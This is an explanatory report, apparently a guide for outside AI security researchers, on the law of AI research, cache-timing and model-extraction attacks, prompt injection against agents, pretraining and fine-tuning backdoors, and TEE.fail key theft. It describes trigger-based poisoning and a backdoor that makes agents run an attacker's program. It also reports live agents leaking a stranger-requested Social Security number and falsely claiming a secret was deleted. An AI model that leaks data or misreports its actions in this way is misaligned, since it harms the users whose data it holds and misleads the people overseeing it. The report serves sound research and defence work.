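Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. The government has drafted a defence for security researchers in its National Security Bill, but they would need to be UK nationals with current chartered status from the UK Cyber Security Council. *Policy Pulse* cites an analysis that the defence would cover only about 300 of the country's 69,600 security professionals, or 0.4%.

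Even researchers covered by the draft defence could only scan systems, which means probing them from outside to see what they expose. A chartered British researcher could check which of a company's servers were visible from the internet, but a foreign doctoral student in the same laboratory could not rely on the defence. Neither would have a defence for using a prompt injection to read private files. The draft also leaves out work done by AI agents, which researchers increasingly use for such tasks.

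### The safe-harbour proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises so that researchers could be protected without waiting for new laws. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any conflicting terms of service. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and it would offer an appeal and restore any account suspended by mistake.

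In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain protection by calling themselves researchers, because protection would depend on what people had done. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud, for example, would have broken the rules and could not claim it. This test works well in lawsuits, where a court can examine the evidence afterwards, but less well for account suspensions, because a company may have to decide within minutes whether a run of suspicious requests is an attack.

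Under the proposal, universities or the NAIRR computing programme could vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or the company could review suspensions on appeal. The University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary for researchers who want Meta's social media data. Vouching would be faster for people at large institutions, but independent researchers would still depend on appeals, and some universities might not want the responsibility.

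Developers could promise most of this by contract without any new law, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, but they cannot guarantee that prosecutors or other companies won't take legal action against a researcher.

### What developers promise

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to research on the safety of its models. When the Knight First Amendment Institute published the open letter, it found that other developers had promised less. The table uses the latest wording available for each company, but some of it is old, so researchers should check the current terms before relying on the table.

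| Developer | What its policy covers | Research on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (July 2024) | Security research and "model issues research" | Protected if it follows the rules, but earns no reward |
| Anthropic (May 2026) | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Outside the programme, though Anthropic welcomes reports |
| IBM (February 2025) | Good-faith security research | Not mentioned in the definition |
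| Cohere (March 2024) | Stress tests and adversarial attacks on its API | Allowed, with no explicit promise not to sue |
| Google and Meta (March 2024) | Conventional security research | Not protected |

OpenAI's promise is the broadest of the five in the table. Its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI still promises safe harbour to people who study jailbreaks. Researchers must keep details confidential until OpenAI releases them, which it aims to do within 90 days. In March, OpenAI (2026) added a separate bounty for safety problems, including prompt injections that hijack an agent at least half the time. This bounty does not cover ordinary jailbreaks either.

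Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but it excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of the company's models. It also invites people to email Anthropic about jailbreaks, so a researcher can report one as invited even though the promise doesn't cover how she found it. The company would have little reason to sue someone who was helping it, but a researcher might feel less sure of that before publishing an embarrassing result.

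Anthropic also reserves the sole right to decide whether someone acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues criticised this kind of clause in 2024 and considered its removal the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. Anthropic's May 2026 rules for its public bounty still included it. Both companies run programmes for selected jailbreak testers, who must apply and sign confidentiality agreements.

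Companies can adopt HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which covers good-faith testing for any "unintended outcome", so a study of bias would qualify. A company that adopts it waives conflicting terms and promises not to sue or report the researcher. The statement does not mention account suspensions, although a company would struggle to justify suspending someone for breaking a term it had waived. Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing.

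Stanford HAI reported in 2025 that none of the seven developers its researchers examined in 2024 offered comprehensive protection. The newer Anthropic and OpenAI documents still do not offer it, since neither company promises to leave a good-faith researcher's account open.

### State AI laws

Several American states have passed or proposed laws on frontier AI, and these mostly affect people who use a model to test another system. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, a disclose.io analysis from August 2026, covers ten bills from seven states. Four had become law by then, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The bills require large developers to take steps such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents. None of them creates an offence or a safe harbour for researchers.

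Michigan's bill, HB 4668, and Connecticut's law define a cyberattack differently, which matters to security testers. The Michigan bill would require developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and makes no distinction between a criminal and a tester with a contract. Under Connecticut's law, a cyberattack requires access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization". If a hospital hires a security firm to attack its network and the firm uses Claude to help, the test is not a cyberattack under Connecticut's law because the hospital authorised it.

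Connecticut's wording is clearly better, and other states could easily copy it. But it only defines the danger that developers must plan for, so Anthropic could still refuse the firm's requests.

Disclose.io argues that the bills could nevertheless make developers refuse more security research. Its argument has five steps:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Large developers must write a safety framework | Statutes and bills |
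| The framework must include cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk | Those statutes and bills that name cyberattacks |
| Developers must act to reduce that risk | Statutes and bills |
| Their safeguards cannot easily tell research from misuse | Voluntary draft guidance from the federal standards body, NIST |
| State law makes developers tighten those safeguards further | Inference |

The harm thresholds are a reason to doubt the last step of this argument. Michigan's bill concerns attacks that cause more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California's law and those modelled on it use 50 deaths or serious injuries, or the same amount of damage. No authorised test comes close to causing that much harm. Disclose.io accepts this, but replies that developers restrict the abilities that could lead to a disaster, and that routine tests use many of the same abilities.

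Developers can verify users in advance, which weakens the fourth step. The NIST guidance also recommends a safe harbour for good-faith safety researchers and support for researchers vetted by developers. A company that followed all of the guidance might therefore refuse fewer legitimate requests.

The inference is plausible because a company lawyer is more likely to get into trouble for allowing an attack than for turning away a tester, but recent events do not settle it. Commercial models were already refusing security work before most of these laws existed. Since California's law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic has loosened some of its limits on security research and tightened others.

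Researchers could measure refusals before and after 1 January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect. The result would be hard to interpret because developers often change their models and filters for other reasons and usually offer the same service in every state. Reading the published safety frameworks would be easier. If a developer wrote in its framework that staff must refuse even authorised testing because of a state law, that would be good evidence for disclose.io's argument.

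Disclose.io also wants each bill to state that it does not require developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user has permission to test. This would be worth adding even if the inference is wrong, because it would have almost no downside and would give a developer's lawyers text to cite.

### A checklist for one study

Suppose an American university laboratory wants to repeat Marcus and Southen's work. It plans to send Midjourney 500 prompts and count how many of the images closely match stills from films. One member of the team lives in London. The state AI laws place no duties on the team, but it should do the following before it starts:

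1. Save a dated copy of Midjourney's terms and look for a safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues found none in 2024. The team should ask for written permission that waives any conflicting terms, and the university's lawyers should decide what to do if Midjourney refuses.
2. Open an account for this study alone, with its own email address and payment card, so that a ban doesn't interrupt other projects.
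3. Stay within the ordinary service. Typing prompts into a paid account carries a fairly low risk under the CFAA. Looking at other customers' private images would be much riskier, and so would opening an account under a false name after a ban.
4. Plan without the protections for security research. Reproducing a film still is probably not a security flaw, so the Justice Department's policy may not apply. The copyright exemption may not apply either, though the team is unlikely to need it if it only types prompts.
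5. Consider the film studios, which could object to the images even if Midjourney consents. The team should keep the full set private and publish only the examples it needs.
6. Get separate legal advice for the member in London. The draft British defence covers only scanning, so it would not help her even if she were a chartered UK national.
7. Ask the university to confirm in writing that it will pay for legal help, including for students and outside collaborators.
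8. Agree on what to do if Midjourney suspends the account. The team should stop testing, save the suspension notice and appeal. If it has sent the prompts in random order, it can still report a result from the ones it completed.

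## Testing commercial models and agents from outside

Once the legal checks are done, the team can start sending prompts. Researchers have drawn strong conclusions from black-box access alone, but only when they designed their studies to rule out other explanations.

### From a suspicion to a test

Suppose a group suspects that email assistants obey instructions hidden in messages. It starts with a threat model in which the attacker can send the user one email, cannot see the assistant's settings, and wants the assistant to forward a particular file. The group can then replace a vague claim like "email assistants are insecure" with one it can test, such as "this assistant forwards the file in more than 5% of attempts".

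It also needs a control, which is the same test without the suspected cause. Here, the control is the same email without the hidden instruction. If the assistant still sometimes forwards the file, the instruction may not be the cause.

A single attempt proves little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Even if 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%, which is enough for an attacker who can send thousands of emails. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, so someone on the team should try to beat the specific defence being tested. The group should also record which version of the model it tested, as in any study of a closed model.

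### Timing a shared cache

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used response times to find out whether companies were sharing prompt caches between customers. The researchers, all at Stanford, tested 17 API providers in September and October 2024.

A language model reads a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes numbers that it uses to process later tokens. In nearly all chat models, these numbers depend only on that token and those before it, so two prompts with the same opening produce the same numbers for that opening. A provider can store the numbers and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. This is called prompt caching, and it makes the answer start sooner.

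If unrelated customers share a cache, response speed becomes a side channel. For example, if a lawyer sends a long prompt for the first time and the answer starts unusually quickly, somebody else has probably just sent a prompt with the same opening.

To test whether accounts shared a cache, the researchers used one account as the victim and another as the attacker. The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times. The attacker then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token of the answer. As a control, the researchers timed fresh random prompts of the same length, which no cache could hold. They took 250 measurements of each kind in random order, so that a busy period on the provider's servers would not slow only one kind.

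An invented example with ten response times of each kind shows how the comparison works. Its figures resemble the researchers' measurements of an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. That model responded in about 35 milliseconds with a cached prompt and about 90 without one.

| Prompt | Response times in milliseconds, sorted |
|---|---|
| Shares the victim's opening | 33, 34, 34, 35, 35, 36, 38, 89, 92, 96 |
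| Fresh random letters | 77, 80, 88, 89, 94, 96, 100, 119, 124, 216 |

Three of the shared-opening prompts were slow, perhaps because they reached a server that had not stored the victim's prompt. The researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the time at which the shares of prompts answered in the two sets differ most. After 40 milliseconds, seven of the ten shared-opening prompts had been answered and none of the fresh ones had, a gap of 0.7. Without a cache, chance would produce a gap that large in that direction only about six times in 1,000.

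Gu and colleagues required much stronger evidence: a probability of less than one in 100 million that a result this strong would arise by chance. They tightened this further when they ran several tests on one provider. Such a strict threshold makes sense for a study that names companies. With 250 timings of each kind, a gap of about 0.28 is enough to meet it, so they could detect a cache that worked in fewer than a third of attempts.

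The researchers detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of the eight, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, shared a cache between unrelated customers on at least one model. One test of a chat model with the full 25 victim requests cost between $1.69 and $8.44. After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or correcting their documentation.

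Documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI provided a check on the method. Both companies had stated that their chat models shared a cache within a customer's organisation but not beyond it, and the tests found the same. A negative result doesn't prove that a provider has no cache, however, because DeepSeek openly cached prompts and the tests detected no difference in its response times.

Customers faced a real but fairly narrow risk. An attacker could confirm a guess about how someone's prompt began but could not read the prompt directly. The researchers failed to reconstruct unknown prompts token by token, partly because each guess they sent could also enter the cache. The signal was also weaker for shorter prompts. Long, predictable documents, such as a standard form with a few personal details, seem most exposed.

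One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, a provider where the tests found no caching. The researchers disclose this in the paper and state that they tested Together using the same procedure as for the other providers. They published their code and data, so readers can check this.

### Measuring a hidden model's width

The response times also showed that OpenAI's embedding model processes each token using only the earlier ones, a design detail OpenAI had never published. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues had earlier extracted a more precise secret from OpenAI's models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). This was only partly outside research, because the team came from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, the University of Washington, McGill University and OpenAI itself.

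In its last step, a language model turns a list of internal numbers, called the hidden state, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The length of that list is the model's hidden width, *h*, which gives a rough idea of the model's total size. The vocabulary is much larger. The early LLaMA models had widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The last step is a matrix multiplication:

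scores = **W** × hidden state

The matrix **W** has a row for each token and *h* columns, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* columns, whatever the prompt.

A toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens takes a hidden state (*a*, *b*) and computes the scores (*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, 2*a* − *b*).

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
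| Second | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| Third | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

The third list of scores is the second minus the first, and any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two lists. In linear algebra, the rank is the size of the largest set of lists in which none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is two, so someone can work out that the width is two without seeing a hidden state.

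Rounding errors blur the pattern in a real model, so the researchers instead calculated singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to the scores, and looked for a sudden drop. They first tried this on six open models whose widths they knew. Five of the results were within one of the correct width. The sixth was 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose official width is 768, but the researchers found that the model effectively used only 757 dimensions. Testing a method on open models first is worth copying, because an outside group can seldom look up the right answer for a closed model.

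Commercial APIs did not show every token's score. OpenAI's gave the log probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers combined these two features to recover the remaining scores.

The researchers found that two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, at a cost of about $1 and $2. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about $200 and $800. The researchers also copied the whole matrix **W** from ada and babbage for $4 and $12, apart from an unknown linear transformation. They estimated that doing the same to the GPT-3.5 models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not try. OpenAI had approved the work in advance. It confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish those of GPT-3.5.

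OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One remedy Carlini and colleagues suggested was to stop customers from using log probabilities and score adjustments in the same request, because combining them makes the attack about ten times cheaper.

The researchers had copied only one of the model's many layers, saw no obvious way to copy the others, and knew of no immediate practical use for the one they had. But they had shown that two ordinary features, used together, could leak part of a closed model. Restricting such features also hinders outside research, because log probabilities are one of the cheapest ways to notice that a model has changed.

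### Planting instructions for agents

Agents need different tests because their actions matter as well as their text. The best-known test of prompt injection against them is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from ETH Zurich. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, set in a simulated office, bank, travel service and workplace chat.

In a typical test, the user asks the agent to summarise unread emails and send the summary to a team leader. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the user's calendar to an outside server. When the agent has finished, a program inspects the simulated office to see whether the agent sent the calendar.

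*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a useful control for prompt injection tests. Testers also give the agent the attacker's task openly, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent still can't do the task, such as sending a calendar to a server, a failed attack shows incompetence rather than security. Testers also measure how many of the user's own tasks the agent completes, because a defence that blocked every action would stop all attacks but be useless.

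AgentDojo's original attacks were fairly simple, as the ETH Zurich researchers acknowledged. CAISI, the American testing agency, showed how much this mattered in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. Its staff fixed several bugs in AgentDojo and tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and red teamers from the UK's AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time.

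The testers had developed the new attacks on some of the office tasks and measured success on others. Otherwise, they might merely have tuned the attacks to a few tasks. The attacks also worked in the bank, the travel service and the workplace chat.

CAISI then tried five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed. The smaller rise suggests that some scenarios nearly always worked and others almost never did. A study that repeats ten scenarios 100 times therefore provides much less evidence than 1,000 independent attempts would, and adding new scenarios would usually help more than repeating the same ones.

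Newer tests are more realistic. *StepGuard* (2026) describes one called AgentDyn, which has longer tasks involving shopping, daily life and the programming site GitHub. Some of the third-party instructions in AgentDyn are helpful, so an agent whose defence makes it ignore all of them will fail at useful work. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in seven harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and memory). Testing several harnesses is sensible because the same model may be safer in one than in another. But OpenAI had already released GPT-6 models when the paper appeared in October.

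### Attackers who adapt

Other researchers have also found large jumps in attack success, like CAISI's from 11% to 81%. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

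The original tests had mostly used a fixed list of old attacks, or general-purpose attack software run with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead used software that adjusted its attacks to the defence after each failure. Two defences that mark or repeat the user's real instructions let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but the adaptive attack got past both more than 95% of the time.

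More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest. Together they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A university without much computing power can therefore do useful work by asking colleagues to try to break its defence before publishing.

These results show that a determined attacker can break the defences, but not how often criminals will do so. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A filter that stops lazy attackers still has some value, but a paper that claims a defence is robust should report the results of attacks by skilled people who knew how the defence worked.

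Public contests can attract many skilled attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a contest organised by the company Gray Swan AI, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

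Even the lowest rate, 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, would still mean about 100 successful attacks if the contestants had divided their attempts evenly among the models. The rates also depend on who took part and how often they repeated a trick, so they are better for comparing models within the contest than for predicting results elsewhere.

According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A group that tests only the weakest model will therefore learn little about the others.

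### Live agents in a laboratory

A simulated office contains only the problems its designers thought of. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), many of them at Northeastern University in Boston, looked for others by giving six agents real email accounts, storage and control of their own virtual machines. Four agents ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents by email and on the chat service Discord, and tried to make them misbehave.

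The paper describes 11 cases of failure. One agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in its owner's email. When the stranger asked for the whole email instead, the agent handed over the number along with bank and medical details. Another agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested wiping its own email setup and did so once she agreed. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email in the online mailbox.

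Shapira and colleagues also report failed attacks, which many red-teaming papers leave out. An agent rejected more than 14 versions of one set of planted instructions and false claims of authority. Another refused to forge the sender of an email. Several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one of them succeeded.

The study shows that these failures can happen in a realistic setting, which was its stated aim. It cannot show how common they are, because the team didn't record every failed attempt, or whether Kimi or Claude was safer, because their agents had different owners and faced different attacks. The agents had unusually broad permissions, their scheduling software often failed, and the team upgraded the software partway through. A company could reasonably reply that a careful customer would set up the agents differently.

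A follow-up study could measure how often an agent reveals the number in the Social Security case. The team would make 100 fresh copies of one agent, each with the same mailbox and an invented number. They would ask half the copies for the number directly and the other half for the whole email, then use a program to search the replies for the number. If two of the 50 direct requests and 41 of the 50 indirect ones succeeded, the indirect request would have an 82% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 90%. The team could then repeat the test with other models and narrower permissions.

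### Counting successes correctly

Searching for an invented number is easy, but researchers often want to know something harder to detect, such as whether an answer gives real help with a crime. They commonly use another model to grade the answers because there are thousands to read.

A grader's mistakes matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks really succeed. The grader recognises nine of them but wrongly counts 5% of the 990 failures, or about 50, as successes. The study then reports 59 successes, a rate of 5.9% when the true rate is 1%. Checking the 59 by hand would remove the false successes, and checking a random sample of the other 941 would show whether the grader was missing many real ones.

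Attack software that learns from a grader's scores may learn to fool the grader instead of the model under test. Nasr and colleagues warned of this problem and checked their successful attacks by hand.

AgentDojo's programs avoid the problem by checking what changed in the simulated office. Testers also shouldn't rely on the agent's own report. The agent that wiped its email setup, for example, reported that the secret had been deleted when it hadn't.

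### Knowing which model answered

Even a correct result is hard to reproduce if the paper doesn't identify the model tested. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 73.6% gave too little detail for readers to identify the exact model, and none of those papers discussed the problem.

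Evertz and colleagues also measured how much the version matters. They gave models a secret key and made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each version. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 4.63% of attempts and another in 16.11%, so a paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either figure. Open models have a similar problem, because people often run compressed copies to save memory. Attacks on one CodeLlama model succeeded about 18% of the time when it was uncompressed and 70% of the time in its most compressed form.

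Recording the version name doesn't fully solve this, because a provider can change the service behind the name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints (each being one model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. These fluctuate a little even when the model stays the same, since other customers' requests and differences in hardware affect the calculation, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in the averages.

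Endpoints at the provider Fireworks changed about 2.2 times a year on average, and those at Chutes about 0.8 times. If changes come at random, a three-month study would have a 42% chance of encountering at least one at Fireworks and an 18% chance at Chutes. The cause might be new weights, different software or different hardware, and the method cannot distinguish between them. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so cost is little reason not to run them. But the checks need log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects to many providers.

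*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes in a model using only the text of its answers. The researchers set the model to its least random mode and searched for prompts where two tokens were almost tied to come first in the answer, so that even a tiny change in the model would break the tie. If a prompt used to produce each token half the time, the chance that an unchanged model would produce the same one 20 times in a row is about two in a million. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints and easily found such prompts on most.

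Providers themselves can miss changes. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A laboratory testing the model in those weeks could have published a result that reflected a fault Anthropic later fixed.

A provider might also deliberately serve a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a dishonest provider that swaps the model for only some requests, or answers suspicious-looking requests with the genuine one. Test prompts should therefore look like ordinary traffic. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) could detect a swap affecting 10% of requests by sending a few hundred prompts, which cost cents in API charges. They kept false alarms within their limit on all 26 honest endpoints they tested.

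Both methods compare the service with a copy of the genuine model, so they suit open-weight models that other companies host. Nobody outside Anthropic has such a copy of Claude. An outside group can test whether Claude's answers have changed since last month, but it has to trust Anthropic about which model it first tested.

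## Experiments on training data, open weights and hardware

A group that runs its own model doesn't have to rely on a company to tell it which model it is testing. It can choose every document in the training data, stop training halfway, and compare the result with a second model that differs in only one respect. It can also retrain an open-weight model, or buy a chip and attack it. None of this requires a developer's permission, although developers' staff and money have contributed to much of the best work. The main uncertainty is how far results from models a university can afford apply to frontier models.

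### Poisoning a model from the start

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. That text comes largely from the public web, where an attacker can plant documents meant to give the model a backdoor. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data. This was reassuring for large models, because even 0.1% of the text for a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) would be roughly 155,000 documents.

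Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They came from a state agency (AISI), a developer (Anthropic) and three outside research institutions (the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich). They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

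With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every size, and with 100 it failed. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of the training set at 20 tokens per parameter gives the poisoned share:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
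| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, that is about one token in 620,000. The researchers trained 72 models, including three of each kind to check that the result was not a fluke.

Gibberish does little harm, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without any further training. They did not show that 250 documents could make a model leak data or write insecure code, or that the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, they taught a partly trained open model, Pythia, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared.

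### From web page to agent

Souly and colleagues put the poison directly into the training data, but a real attacker would have to get it past a developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for comments posted on ordinary websites. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comment sections. When the researchers inserted comments into saved copies of such pages, 71.9% of the comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters:

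0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. A botnet could do this, but it is much harder than posting 250 web pages. The true number may be higher, because many sites block automated comments, and the researchers didn't test this by spamming them. The estimate also depends on the filters of one open project, Dolma 3, and OpenAI's filters could be better or worse.

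In the most worrying follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poisoned data was meant to make the agents download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur on Anthropic's own machines.

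After all the clean training, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests. On a single try, it produced the command 50.9% of the time on average. Models trained without poison never produced it. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability, so a developer would not have detected the poisoning from those tests.

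This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens, which is far more than the gibberish experiment used. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a rare string of characters. In the single training run they did with it, the command appeared for 1.4% of requests. These results don't support quoting "250 documents" as the number needed to take over an agent.

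### Altering open-weight models

Training from scratch is expensive, so most university experiments fine-tune a finished open-weight model instead. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, adding examples in which the model complied with harmful requests that ended with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One model, with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it.

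The same model shows why such experiments need a control. It answered 75% of a set of easy science questions correctly, while the original Llama had answered 95%. The fine-tuning itself caused the drop, not the poison, since a Llama fine-tuned without any poison scored only 50%. This was probably in part because the fine-tuning examples contained no multiple-choice questions.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean training data makes a poison work. The researchers told a copy of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. Another copy, trained on the same lists plus 100,000 that an ordinary copy had written for other users, answered Michael in German 72%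 of the time and everyone else in English.

Every poisoned example contains both a number task and the name Michael, so training could link the German habit to either. The researchers think it mostly goes to the number task, which does not come up when Michael asks for a story. The clean examples have the same task without the name or the habit, and that leaves the name as the better explanation. A simple formula describes the idea:

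*L* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

*L* is the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1. *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* set how hard it is to link the habit to the task and to the name. The researchers set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the similarity of these results to the measured 0% and 72% does not test the formula.

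The effect also appeared with more harmful behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen on answers that cheated to satisfy a grader, each paired with an instruction to cheat. Under the same instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned (harmful or hostile to people). The rate rose to 15.7% when the researchers replaced most of the cheating answers in the training data with honest ones paired with an ordinary instruction.

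A company that buys training data might check it by training a small model on that data alone. In cases like these it would find almost nothing, so it should also test the data mixed with whatever it plans to add. But Clarke and colleagues studied only two small language models, and nearly always trained a small set of additional weights instead of the whole model. They have not tested pretraining.

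### Confidential computing and TEE.fail

Some experiments examine the machines that run a model. A developer that rents computers in someone else's data centre can use confidential computing to keep its weights from the owner. The model runs in a sealed area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment (TEE) or secure enclave, and the chip encrypts whatever it stores in memory. The developer also needs evidence that the sealed area is genuine before it sends anything valuable. It gets this through attestation:

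1. The chip loads the program into the sealed area and calculates a fingerprint of it.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its owner should never be able to read.
3. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it intended to run.
4. If both are right, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights.

The protection depends entirely on keeping the signing key secret, because anyone who steals it can sign a false report and receive the weights on an unprotected machine.

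In *TEE.fail* (2025), Jalen Chuang, Alex Seto and colleagues from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Purdue University showed how to steal such keys. They built a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records all the data passing between them. It costs less than $1,000 in off-the-shelf parts, according to The Hacker News (2025). The device worked on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory, and extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines.

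The device reads only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same value in the same location always encrypts to the same result. An attacker can therefore record the encrypted forms of known values and recognise them later. With the stolen keys, the researchers could also run AI programs that appeared to be protected by NVIDIA's confidential computing but were not.

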